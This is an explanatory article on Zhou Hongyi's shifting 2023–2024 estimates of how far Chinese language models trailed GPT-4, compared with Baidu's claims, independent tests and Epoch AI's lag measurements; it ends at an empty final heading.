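# Zhou Hongyi's 2023 estimate that Chinese AI models were two to three years behind GPT-4

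## What Zhou Hongyi said, and how he revised it

On 25 March 2023, Zhou Hongyi, the founder and chairman of the Chinese internet security company 360, estimated that China's large language models were two to three years behind GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released eleven days earlier. He was speaking at the China Development Forum, a Beijing conference hosted by a research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet. Over the following year he repeated the figure, took it back and then gave others, and he did not always compare Chinese models with the same American one.

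A large language model, or simply a model, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce and work with language, for example by answering questions, summarising documents or writing computer code. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought such programs to the general public, appeared on 30 November 2022. OpenAI built it on a model called GPT-3.5, according to Zhu and Liu's *大型语言模型行业图谱* (2024), a Tsinghua University survey of the industry. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. It could take in images as well as text and far outdid its predecessor, according to *地表最强 AI 模型 GPT-4 来了!如何影响现有世界?*, CEIBS's write-up of a business-school talk. On 16 March the search company Baidu presented its own chatbot, Ernie Bot. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, put it about two months behind ChatGPT. A Chinese executive who spoke that spring of the gap with "ChatGPT" could therefore have meant the gap with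 GPT-3.5 or with GPT-4, which were rather different models.

Zhou's company, 360 Security Technology (also called Qihoo 360), owned China's most popular security software and its second most popular browser, according to TechNode's *Qihoo 360's new AI product becomes first in China to pass industry* (2023). It also ran a search engine. The company expected a net loss of 2.5 billion yuan (about $362 million) on revenue of 9.5 billion yuan for 2022, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese cybersecurity giant 360 jumps after founder showcases its self-developed ChatGPT-like bot* (2023).

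Zhou also had his own model on the way. In March 2023, more than a thousand analysts, fund managers and investors joined a conference call in which he explained what it takes to train one. TMTPost's December 2026 retrospective, *从万亿参数到养鸡，互联网大佬们的AI三年*, summarizes his case for 360, which was that its search business had accumulated useful data and that a search engine could reduce a model's invented answers by supplying it with retrieved information.

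### The first figures, February to May 2023

Before GPT-4 came out, Zhou had sounded more hopeful. *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (Shi, 2023), published on 23 February, included remarks by Zhou from the Chinese news outlet The Paper. He said the gap between Chinese companies and foreign giants such as Microsoft and Google was smaller than people imagined, and he hoped China would have world-leading chatbots like ChatGPT in two to three years.

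Here "two to three years" is Zhou's estimate of how long it would take China to lead. A month later, after OpenAI had released GPT-4, he used the same figure for how far Chinese models were behind it. He seems to have favoured this time frame. In the same February remarks, he predicted that ChatGPT would develop a self-awareness that would threaten the human race in two to three years, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact number.

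The English wording of the forum speech comes from China Banking News, which paraphrased Zhou as putting the gap at "only around 2 to 3 years". The "only" may not be a direct quotation, but it fits what he went on to say. He argued that the technical direction of GPT was now clear, that there were "no insurmountable technological barriers", and that China should take the long view and catch up. He said China had a huge advantage in applications, engineering, and turning research into products and selling them. He saw a particular advantage in knowledge annotation, the work of preparing and labelling the examples from which a model learns, which takes educated people, and China has a great many of them.

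Zhou argued, in effect, that OpenAI had already found an approach that worked. What remained was engineering and skilled labour, and China had plenty of both, so it would catch up in time. He offered the estimate of two to three years as encouragement, in a speech in which he called GPT more important than the internet and the iPhone. Quoting the number alone, as an admission of weakness, leaves out that encouragement. The weak point in his reasoning is the assumption that knowing the direction is most of the job, and Zhou himself gave some grounds for doubting that in May.

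On 29 March, Zhou gave a 90-minute talk at a digital security summit in which, by a later press count, he mentioned ChatGPT 166 times. Towards the end he demonstrated 360's prototype chatbot live. Asked how many goals Lionel Messi had scored for Argentina, it answered 100; the right number was 102. Pandaily's *Qihoo 360 Founder Demonstrates Self-developed AI Language Model* reported that the program showed some reasoning ability but made frequent errors on specific questions. Zhou stressed that this was a prototype and not a product launch. The next day 360's shares hit the exchange's 10 percent daily limit at one point and closed up 2.4 percent, at 16.85 yuan.

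On the same day, 30 March, Zhou also used the estimate in responding to a call for a pause in AI training. The Future of Life Institute, which studies technological risks to humanity, had just published an open letter calling on developers to stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Zhou replied on the social network Weibo that a moratorium would not hinder China from developing its own models. He wrote that Chinese developers were "in all honesty two years away from where GPT-4 currently is" (translated by Jiang in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*).

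A halt on everything beyond GPT-4 would not bind a company two years behind GPT-4. Zhou also concluded from this gap that it was too early to worry about the risks, and he added that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development", as quoted in Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023). Yet in the same Weibo post he predicted that some version between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would develop consciousness, and he admitted that nobody had a definitive answer to the security problems this would bring. Within five days, he had described the gap as small enough to close and also as large enough to make caution premature.

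The Weibo post also gave the gap as two years instead of two to three, but English accounts disagree on what the two years measured. Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*, wrote that Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4's level. This describes a lag, the time since the leader first had the ability that the follower has today. Global Times wrote that they should take about two years to reach GPT-4's level, which describes a catch-up time, the time the follower needs to match one fixed model. Zhou never distinguished between the two, which can differ because the follower may move faster or slower than the leader did.

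360 kept working on its prototype. On 26 April Zhou showed it again under the name 360 Smart Brain, and this time it handled several rounds of dialogue well, according to World Internet Conference's *360 Group* (2023). By early June the company had built it into its search engine and opened it for testing.

Around 19 May Zhou set out his view at greater length in a Chinese-language interview with the newspaper Global Times. Zhang and Yang's *环球时报专访AI业内人士* reports that he again put the gap at "about two years". He also said that if GPT-4 was worth 100 points, many Chinese models were worth 60 or 70. He did not explain how the points related to the two years, and the two measures are best read as separate impressions of the same gap. He thought the difference would hardly show in specialised industries.

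In this interview Zhou repeated most of his March argument, including the claim that there were no insurmountable barriers, and explained some of the reasoning behind it. He said that the software frameworks for training large models were open to everyone, and that the design of the models had not changed much in principle from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5; the changes were more in the training methods. He also argued that market leaders tend to keep their work closed, but their competitors have a motive to publish theirs to break the monopoly. For these reasons he thought China was unlikely to run into a technical chokepoint.

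But he also acknowledged that OpenAI had not disclosed its training data or methods, and he was puzzled by how little data it seemed to have needed. As he understood it, OpenAI had used only 100,000 questions to train GPT-3 into GPT-3.5, while many other companies had used several million with poorer results. He said this might be OpenAI's most closely guarded secret. If the choice of examples matters more than their number, a large supply of annotators is worth less than he had suggested. He also said that simply claiming China would overtake the United States might be an empty slogan.

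### The withdrawal of June 2023

Less than a month later he abandoned the figure. On 12 June a version of 360's model became the first in China to pass an evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The evaluation covered "basic capabilities", and passing it did not show how the model compared with any American one. The company launched the model on 13 June, with tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

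At the launch, Zhou recalled his estimate: "I said ChatGPT was two years ahead of domestic large models." He now wanted to take that back, Li Biao reported for the Chinese news site Jiemian. Zhou said Chinese models had caught up with GPT-3.5 "in many aspects" and were gaining on GPT-4 far faster than expected.

It is unclear exactly what Zhou withdrew, because in March he compared Chinese models with GPT-4 and in June he spoke of ChatGPT's lead. If he meant the ChatGPT of 2022, which ran on GPT-3.5, he was saying either that Chinese models had made up most of a two-year gap in under three months or that the gap had never been that large. If he meant GPT-4, he was saying only that two years had been too pessimistic, not that anyone in China had matched it. His remark about the pace of the chase after GPT-4 suggests the second, more modest reading. TMTPost's retrospective describes the withdrawn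 estimate differently, as a lag of "one or two years" behind foreign models in general.

In *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*, published by Yicai Global on 14 June, Lv (2023) quoted Zhou as saying that Chinese models were "already on a par with GPT-3.5", but omitted his qualifier "many aspects". The article does not mention that he had withdrawn his earlier estimate. After recalling the failed answers on stage in March, it attributes to Zhou, in the present tense, the explanation that Chinese models "are two to three years behind". Someone who read only this article would conclude that Zhou still held the estimate he had dropped the day before.

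Lv also presents the two-to-three-year estimate as Zhou's explanation for the chatbot's mistakes. Yicai Global's own report of 30 March had attributed the figure to earlier remarks and printed it next to the line about insurmountable barriers, which matches the forum speech. Li Biao's account of the withdrawal is more reliable because it quotes Zhou directly, and TMTPost's retrospective also reports that he retracted the estimate at the launch.

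The occasion was commercial. Ma (2023), in *360 upped ante in AI large language model*, reported that 360 presented more than 200 AI "digital humans", animated characters that run on the model, and that Zhou called them the company's core innovation. 360's shares closed 5.49 percent higher that day. By noon on 14 June they had slipped 1.6 percent to 15.14 yuan, below their close after the March demonstration. Zhou also said that search companies such as 360 had watched this technology early on, but that if an employee had proposed working on general artificial intelligence, the bosses of several internet companies would probably have told him to go away.

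### New figures, and a change of reasons

In November 2023, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhou again gave a figure, estimating the gap between Chinese firms and OpenAI at "one to one and half years", according to Global Times' *ChatGPT leads Chinese firms by 1-1.5 years, but inferior in application innovation* (2023). He was again using a different comparison, this time with OpenAI as a company, which had unveiled an improved model, GPT-4 Turbo, the week before.

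On 23 February 2024 Zhou told reporters that China could narrow the gap within one or two years. OpenAI had just presented Sora, a program that generates video from written descriptions, and Zhou suspected that the company was holding back other "secret weapons". In Global Times' *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US* (2024), he said the American advantage lay in "determining the technical direction", meaning original choices such as the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. He compared this to the car industry, where companies had bet on hydrogen, hybrids or batteries, and once Tesla showed that batteries worked, China's BYD had a chance to outsell it. He thought catching up in software was even easier, because Chinese teams could follow published papers and open-source projects.

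Zhou conceded that building a general-purpose Chinese model better than GPT-4 might be difficult "for now", though he thought specialised models could beat it in their own fields. He also defended his habit of talking about the gap, saying in effect that people who tell themselves every day that they are far ahead never find out how to catch up.

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Zhou's estimate fell, though not steadily, from "two to three years" to "one or two". Counted from the day he gave them, the first and last estimates both have the gap closing between about early 2025 and early 2026, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean he had become more optimistic.

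| Date of statement | Figure | Measured against | Date it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2023 | two to three years | GPT-4 | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| 30 March 2023 | two years | GPT-4 | March 2025 |
| about 19 May 2023 | about two years | US companies, with GPT-4 as 100 points | about May 2025 |
| November 2023 | one to one and a half years | OpenAI | November 2024 to May 2025 |
| 23 February 2024 | one or two years | the United States | February 2025 to February 2026 |

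Read as forecasts, all five estimates have Chinese models catching up in or near the spring of 2025. Much of the apparent revision is due to the passage of time, and the retraction of June 2023 barely changed the implied date. Zhou may have changed his mind if he chose his points of comparison carefully, because OpenAI kept improving, and a gap of one to one and a half years with the company in November is a bolder claim than the same gap with the GPT-4 of March would have been. His wording in June suggests that he did not choose them carefully.

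His reasons changed more than his dates. *Chinese Firms Should Focus on Specialized AI Models, Not OpenAI's Path* (Zheng, 2024) paraphrases him as saying in November 2024, again in Wuzhen, that the gap with the United States was "not as broad as commonly perceived". Of the four ingredients of a model (computing power, algorithms, software and data), he said China lagged mainly in computing power because of constraints on its chip technology, though eighteen months earlier he had thought a chokepoint unlikely.

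He also said general models had excited him in 2023, but he now believed they could reach only the level of an undergraduate, not a specialist. He thought only companies with the resources of Alibaba or Baidu needed to follow OpenAI's path, and the rest should build specialised models that run on one or two graphics cards.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model. Zhou (2025), in *2025 a crucial year for AI applications*, wrote that DeepSeek's work had narrowed the gap and dispelled the concerns over chips, but he gave no figure for the gap that remained. He gave none in June 2026 either, when he called for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that finds software vulnerabilities on its own. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports that he complained that American organisations could use Mythos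 to scan Chinese systems, while China could not "catch a glimpse" of it.

Zhou returned to his worry about chips in an October 2026 interview, TMTPost's *周鸿祎谈AI*. He judged that Chinese models had reached at least the threshold of the world's top tier, and credited engineering advances and distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The difference in algorithms was narrowing, he said, and computing power was the bottleneck. Chinese chips were improving fast, but total capacity still fell clearly short of what the leading foreign companies had. He proposed that Chinese developers for now train their models on American hardware and run the finished models on Chinese chips.

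## Baidu's two-month claim and the other estimates of 2023

The day before Zhou's speech at the China Development Forum, a Chinese technology outlet ran an interview in which Robin Li said Ernie Bot was one or two months behind ChatGPT. Li's presentation of the chatbot eight days earlier had gone badly.

### The launch of Ernie Bot

On 16 March 2023 Li spoke for about half an hour at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing, using slides and recordings of the chatbot. *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview* (Feng and Pan, 2023) reported that Baidu let only selected users try a test version. The recordings covered literary writing, business copy, mathematical reasoning, understanding Chinese, and producing pictures, audio and video. In one, Ernie Bot said where the author of the novel *The Three-Body Problem* came from and which of two actors was taller.

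The answers were fine, but TMTPost's *文心一言,一场中国男足式的发布会* (2023) likened the event to watching China's men's football team, whose supporters expect it to lose but are still dismayed by how it loses. The event compared poorly with OpenAI's live demonstration two days earlier, in which GPT-4 turned a rough hand-drawn sketch of a website into code in about ten seconds.

Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10 percent and closed 6.4 percent lower, which cut the company's value by about $3 billion. *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) quotes one fund manager's complaint that "so far it's all just PowerPoints". The shares had jumped almost 15 percent in February on the news that a chatbot was coming, so the fall is better evidence of what investors had hoped for than of how far Ernie Bot was from ChatGPT, which nobody outside Baidu could judge from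 recordings.

Li told the audience that the product was "not perfect yet" and that Baidu was launching it because the market demanded it. English reports disagree about how he compared it with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Taylor quotes him as saying that Ernie Bot "is close to ChatGPT or even ChatGPT-4". ITPro's *Baidu unveils 'Ernie' AI, but can it compete with Western AI rivals?* quotes the event's interpreter as saying "our expectations for Ernie Bot are close to ChatGPT or even GPT-4". The Chinese wording in TMTPost's article is more modest than either. There, Li said that measuring up to ChatGPT, or even to GPT-4, was a high bar and that he had found many imperfections in his own testing. The stronger claim in Taylor's quotation was probably a product of translation. Li did not express the gap in months on stage in any of these accounts.

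### What "one or two months" meant

The figure appears in Founder Park's *李彦宏复盘文心一言* (2023), an interview published on 24 March. Zhang Peng, the founder of the technology site GeekPark, asked Li which earlier version of ChatGPT the current Ernie Bot corresponded to. Li replied that in an all-round evaluation Ernie Bot was worse than the best current version of ChatGPT, but not by much, "perhaps a difference of one or two months".

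He also said that Ernie Bot was at about the level ChatGPT had reached in January, and that everyone had long forgotten what ChatGPT was like then. His two-month figure was therefore an estimate of how far Ernie Bot was behind ChatGPT, not a promise to catch up with OpenAI in two months.

He went on to describe a failed attempt to catch up. About two months before the interview, Baidu's staff compared Ernie Bot with the ChatGPT of the day and found it roughly 40 points behind. They studied the answers where it had done worse and thought they could fix the problems in a little over a month. A month later they had fixed most of them, but when they ran the comparison again, the gap had grown to 70 points. These points come from Baidu's internal scoring and can't be converted into a time lag. Either ChatGPT had improved a great deal in that month or the second test was harder, and in both cases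 Baidu's plan to fix a set list of faults had been too simple.

It is unclear which version of ChatGPT Li meant. Paying users could already choose GPT-4 by then, so "the best current version" might include it, and Li said in the same answer that reviewers were comparing Ernie Bot with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 in January, and Baidu also made its internal comparisons before the release. Li's estimate of one or two months makes most sense as a comparison with ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. According to Founder Park's introduction to the interview, GPT-4's release had made Baidu's team anxiously aware that OpenAI was pulling further ahead.

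Zhou, speaking the next day, compared Chinese models in general with GPT-4, whereas Li had compared one Chinese product with the older ChatGPT. Their estimates of "two to three years" and "two months" therefore measure different gaps, and both could have been roughly right if Ernie Bot was close to GPT-3.5 and nobody in China was close to GPT-4. The estimates do conflict on the size of the step between the two American models. OpenAI released them less than four months apart, but Zhou's estimate implies that the step was worth years of work.

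The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?*, from early April, loses part of the hedge in English. It quotes Li as putting the gap at "maybe two months at most", which turns a rough guess into an upper limit. The article does not say where Li said this, though it lists an interview with the Chinese business site 36Kr among its sources. It also suggests that the six-month pause in AI development then under discussion might be enough for Baidu to catch up, which would follow if OpenAI paused and Baidu did not.

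In a speech to Baidu employees on 4 May, Li confirmed that he had told an interviewer the gap was about two months, but said that quoting this alone took it somewhat out of context. According to Tencent's text of the speech, *李彦宏内部讲话* (2023), he said he had immediately explained that the point was how long Baidu would need to catch up, "perhaps soon, perhaps never", and not the two months themselves.

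That "never" is the most useful thing Li said on the subject. Although he had a reason to sound grave, because he wanted 40,000 employees to change how they worked and called the matter one of life and death for the company, he separated the size of the gap from the time needed to close it. A company can stay two months behind for good if its competitor also keeps improving. The forecast would have been far too gloomy if the competing model were fixed, since Baidu was improving quickly. Li told the same audience that Ernie Bot had gone through four major upgrades in little more than a month.

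### Baidu's later claims and the tests

An early user of Ernie Bot gave it 65 points out of 100 and said GPT-4 would get 90, in a long review on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu that The China Project summarised. The reviewer found Ernie Bot quick, sometimes quicker than GPT-4, and thought it handled mathematics better than GPT-3.5, but its answers were often clunky and its help with computer code was rudimentary. The scores are one person's and were not based on a fixed set of questions. The review still fits Li's account fairly well, since it puts Ernie Bot near GPT-3.5 and clearly below GPT-4.

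In *ChatGPT vs Ernie Bot*, Feng compared the two chatbots and found that Ernie Bot did better on recent events, because ChatGPT's information stopped in 2021, and worse on Chinese politics, where it avoided some of the questions. A gap in months cannot capture these differences, which had little to do with how advanced the underlying models were.

In late June Baidu announced Ernie 3.5, a new model that it said had overtaken GPT-3.5 in overall ability and GPT-4 in several Chinese-language skills. The evidence was a test by the state-run newspaper China Science Daily, which used benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models). South China Morning Post's *Baidu says latest version of Ernie Bot has surpassed ChatGPT 3.5* names two of them. AGIEval consists of standardised exams written for people, and C-Eval has thousands of multiple-choice questions in Chinese across 52 disciplines.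 The claim about GPT-3.5 is plausible, given where Ernie Bot stood in March. The claim about GPT-4 is narrower than it sounds, because picking the right option in a Chinese exam is very different from drafting a report or writing a program.

On 17 October Li dropped the qualification about Chinese, saying that the new Ernie 4.0 was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4", according to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). This time he ran the demonstration live, with spoken questions about buying property, mathematics problems and a request for a martial-arts novel. Baidu's shares fell about 1.5 percent. The new version went to invited users first, according to CNN (2023), although Ernie Bot had been open to the public since August and had more than 45 million users.

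If Li was right, Baidu had matched GPT-4 seven months after its release. Two weeks later, L-Squared, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, and Zhang, one of its editors, began testing a claim that the policy researcher Helen Toner and her co-authors had made in Foreign Affairs in June, that China's language models trailed "years, not months" behind. *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test* covered five tasks for which an office worker in China might use a bilingual model: editing English, brainstorming and planning, summarising, writing Chinese, and finding information online. L-Squared and Zhang wrote two open-ended prompts for each task and, between 2 and 15 November, gave them to GPT-4 and three Chinese models: Ernie 4.0, ChatGLM2 from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, and Kimi from Moonshot AI, a start-up founded that April.

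Ernie 4.0 did poorly. Its chat window accepted only 2,000 characters at a time, so the testers had to split an English passage of under 500 words into three pieces for editing. When they asked Ernie to summarise a podcast about development in Kenya, it described a comparison between the economies of North and South Tasmania, though the transcript mentioned Kenya 34 times and Tasmania once. When they asked for its sources, it explained how to use a search engine and suggested Google, which China blocks, ahead of Baidu.

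GPT-4 edited English better than any of the Chinese models, but Kimi did surprisingly well. L-Squared and Zhang saw no large difference between the two in brainstorming, summarising, writing Chinese or searching the web. They concluded that the gap was "not that big" for office work and that a gap of "years" was doubtful.

Ten prompts is a small sample, and L-Squared and Zhang themselves called their method "far from rigorous". They also pointed out that GPT-4 was seventeen points ahead of Kimi on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. The gap there depends heavily on which American model is used, since they list a score of 89 for the new GPT-4 Turbo and 75 for the original GPT-4. Still, Li had said "in any respect", and a single clear counterexample, such as the Tasmanian summary, is enough to refute that. The results also suggest that Baidu by then represented China as a whole poorly, since a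 seven-month-old company had the better chatbot.

A larger test followed in January 2024, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory released OpenCompass 2.0, a new version of its evaluation system. It combines models' scores on abilities including knowledge, language and reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, with 61.8 out of 100. Ernie 4.0, Zhipu's GLM-4 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max came just below it, according to *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning* (Liu, 2024).

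On total score alone, Baidu's claim looks nearly right, especially since the comparison was with GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model than the GPT-4 Li had named. But Chen Kai, a scientist at the laboratory, warned that the small difference did not mean equal ability. The Chinese models were close in knowledge and language but still had a long way to go in reasoning, and a combined score can hide such a gap. His colleague Lin Dahua said the weakness in reasoning ruled them out for serious business uses such as analysing a company's accounts, where a mistake in calculation matters more than in casual conversation.

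In March 2024 the South China Morning Post (2024) reported that Baidu had repeatedly said over the previous year that its AI could match or surpass OpenAI's, and that users had criticised these claims online.

### Other estimates

Researchers and executives with less at stake in Ernie Bot were mostly more cautious than Li, and few of them estimated the gap in months or years. In *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say* (Liu, 2023), published on 30 May, Yang Zhiming, the founder of the AI company iDeepWise, put Chinese models "one to two generations" behind OpenAI. He thought time was a poor measure of the gap because OpenAI would develop faster and faster. Qiu Xipeng, who led work on Fudan University's model Moss, said that Chinese models resembled ChatGPT in conversation but fell short as tools for work, and would not reach the same level for months. Huang Yan, who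 runs a technology innovation centre in Shanghai, said Chinese models were behind because no Chinese developer had invested as much as OpenAI.

Measuring the gap in generations avoids the false precision of months, but generations vary in length. OpenAI took two and a half years to get from GPT-3, in May 2020, to ChatGPT, and then three and a half months to get to GPT-4, so "one generation behind" could mean a gap of either length.

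That July, Dong Yuxiao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University who worked on the GLM models, used the same idea. In *ChatGLM*, the slides of a talk, he wrote that the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed a "generational gap" in "our" research on large models. He did not express the gap in years, but his slides include a comparison that makes this possible for an earlier pair of models. GLM-130B, which his group released in August 2022, came close to or equalled the accuracy of the 2020 GPT-3 in a Stanford University evaluation. Catching up therefore took at most about 27 months, which is within Zhou's range of two to three years. Both models were released before ChatGPT, when Chinese companies had less reason to hurry, so the next step would not necessarily take as long.

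The speech-technology company iFlytek aimed to match GPT-4 in the first half of 2024, which would mean a catch-up time of roughly ten to fifteen months. iFlytek was setting a goal for its own product, but it named both the model and the deadline, so anyone could later check whether it had succeeded.

At a conference on 23 December 2023, Dou Dejing, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua who had earlier headed a laboratory at Baidu Research, said that China's best models had reached the level of GPT-3.5 and that the gap with GPT-4 was narrowing (Global Times, *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4 is narrowing*, 2023). Li had declared that gap closed two months earlier. His view fits the tests less well than Dou's, though Kimi's performance in November suggests that Dou was a little harsh on the best Chinese models.

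| Speaker | Date | Reference model | Figure or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, Baidu | 24 March 2023 | ChatGPT | one or two months behind |
| Yang Zhiming, iDeepWise | 30 May 2023 | OpenAI's models | one to two generations behind |
| Qiu Xipeng, Fudan University | 30 May 2023 | ChatGPT | not level for months |
| Helen Toner and co-authors | June 2023 | international competitors | "years, not months" behind |
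| Baidu, on Ernie 3.5 | late June 2023 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | ahead of GPT-3.5; ahead of GPT-4 in some Chinese skills |
| Dong Yuxiao, Tsinghua University | July 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | a generational gap |
| Robin Li, on Ernie 4.0 | 17 October 2023 | GPT-4 | no gap |
| iFlytek | 2023 | GPT-4 | to match it in the first half of 2024 |
| Dou Dejing, Tsinghua University | 23 December 2023 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | level with GPT-3.5; behind GPT-4 but gaining |

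## How a gap is turned into months, and how the 2023 figures fared

Zhou's estimate is too pessimistic if he meant the lag, roughly right if he meant the time needed to match one particular American model, and too optimistic if he meant the time needed to catch up with whatever the Americans have by then.

### Lag, catch-up time and drawing level

The lag looks back from today:

lag = today's date − date when the leader first had the follower's present ability

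Catch-up time concerns one fixed model and starts with its release:

catch-up time = date when the follower matches the model − date when the leader released it

Catching up with the leading model is harder than reaching a fixed target, because the leader keeps improving. A follower that is 20 points behind and narrows the gap by 10 points a year catches up in two years. If it improves only as fast as the leader, the gap stays at 20 points.

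Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading country's best model scored 100 in January 2020 and gained 10 points a year, reaching 120 in January 2022. The other country's best model reached 100 that same month. Its lag is two years whatever happens next, but the other two quantities depend on how fast it improves after that.

| Follower's speed from January 2022 | Lag in January 2022 | Catch-up time with the 120-point model | Time to draw level |
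|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points a year | 2 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 points a year | 2 years | 2 years | never |
| 5 points a year | 2 years | 4 years | never |

A follower that is two years behind will take two years to reach the leader's current level only if it progresses as fast as the leader did. Zhou argued that China would go faster because OpenAI had already shown what works. A shortage of chips could slow it down.

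### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Measuring the gap requires a score that works for models released years apart. A single benchmark isn't enough, because weak models get almost every question wrong and strong ones soon get almost every question right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 2025 paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which resembles one used in educational testing to compare students who sat different exams.

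The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* links a model's ability C to a benchmark's difficulty D and slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of about 145, but as a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI and only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published results. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

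To compare the two countries, Epoch AI keeps only the models that had their country's highest score when they came out. For each day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model and finds how long ago the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. That length of time is the lag. From 2023 to the end of 2025 it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

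### Why points do not convert into months

The vertical distance between the staircases is a difference in score, but people often quote it as if it were the gap in time. *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, uses scores from Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 percent, and Stanford HAI concludes that the gap has "effectively closed".

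The percentage means very little, because Arena's scale, like the chess ratings it is based on, has an arbitrary zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, the models would be no different, but the same 39-point gap would be more than 8 percent. Under the usual chess formula, voters would prefer the answer from an American model with a 39-point lead about 56 times in 100.

The Index's figures allow a rough conversion of the gap into time. The best American model had 1,405 points in February 2025, so the American frontier rose by 98 points in 13 months, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, 39 points is about five months. The 2.7 percent gap, which sounds like a tie, is therefore also a gap of about five months. If American models had improved half as fast, the same 39 points would have been about ten months.

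The number of months that a point represents varies just as much on Epoch AI's scale. GPT-4 scored 125.76 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.57 almost a year later, so American developers took nearly twelve months to gain less than one point. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been 8 points behind the best closed ones, a gap that Epoch AI equates with an average of only four months.

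Sources also disagree about whether a point means the same amount of capability across the scale. Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the steps comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. This is a good objection, but it matters more for differences in score than for lags, because finding when an American model first reached a given Chinese model's level only requires ranking the models correctly, not measuring the distances between them.

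### Zhou's figures

Epoch AI's 14-month figure is the time between the releases of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2, which came out on 7 May 2024. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.54 to GPT-4's 125.76, which counts as equal under the one-point rule. The first Chinese model in the table to score higher than GPT-4 is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released on 19 September 2024, with 129.26. If catching up requires a higher score, it took 18 months.

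Epoch AI's scores also shift a little whenever it adds data. In a later version of the index, DeepSeek-V2 is 1.6 points below GPT-4 and no longer counts as equal. Another Alibaba model, Qwen2-72B, released on 7 June 2024, takes its place. The uncertainty range around GPT-4's score is about nine points wide, so the exact month is uncertain. A catch-up time of 14 to 18 months covers all three candidates.

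The published maximum of 14 months probably somewhat understates the longest lag. Counted from GPT-4's release, the lag would have kept growing after May 2024 and reached 18 months in September, because the table has no better Chinese model until Qwen2.5-72B that month.

Read as the time needed to catch up, Zhou's March 2023 estimate meant that Chinese models would match GPT-4 between March 2025 and March 2026. Chinese developers matched it six to ten months before March 2025, so he was too pessimistic. iFlytek's target of the first half of 2024 was closer, although under the one-point rule DeepSeek met it rather than iFlytek.

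Zhou's figure is easier to defend if it is read as a lag. Tsinghua's GLM-130B was about as accurate as the GPT-3 of May 2020. If it was still China's best model in March 2023, the lag was 34 months, which is within "two to three years". But Baidu had presented Ernie Bot nine days before Zhou spoke, and if Ernie Bot was about as good as GPT-3.5, the lag was less than four months. Epoch AI's table contains no Ernie model, so it does not show how good Ernie Bot was.

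Zhou named GPT-4, so it would be unfair to judge his estimate by whether China had drawn level with the best American models. By that standard, it was too hopeful. On 25 March 2026, three years after his speech, the highest American score in Epoch AI's later table was 158.55, for GPT-5.4 Pro, and the highest Chinese score was 148.22, for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

In November 2023, Zhou put the gap at "one to one and a half years", which was about right as a lag. The Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B on 2 November, eleven months after ChatGPT came out. It scored 117.26, just above GPT-3.5's 116.62.

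It was a little long as a catch-up time. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model that November, scored 125.98 in the later version of the index. Qwen2-72B came within a point of that score seven months after OpenAI unveiled the model, and Qwen2.5-72B passed it after ten months.

It failed as a forecast that China would be level with OpenAI between November 2024 and May 2025, though China came close in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.33 in Epoch AI's comparison against 142.28 for OpenAI's o1. In April OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.76, and no Chinese model in the comparison had passed that by the end of the year.

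### Li's two months

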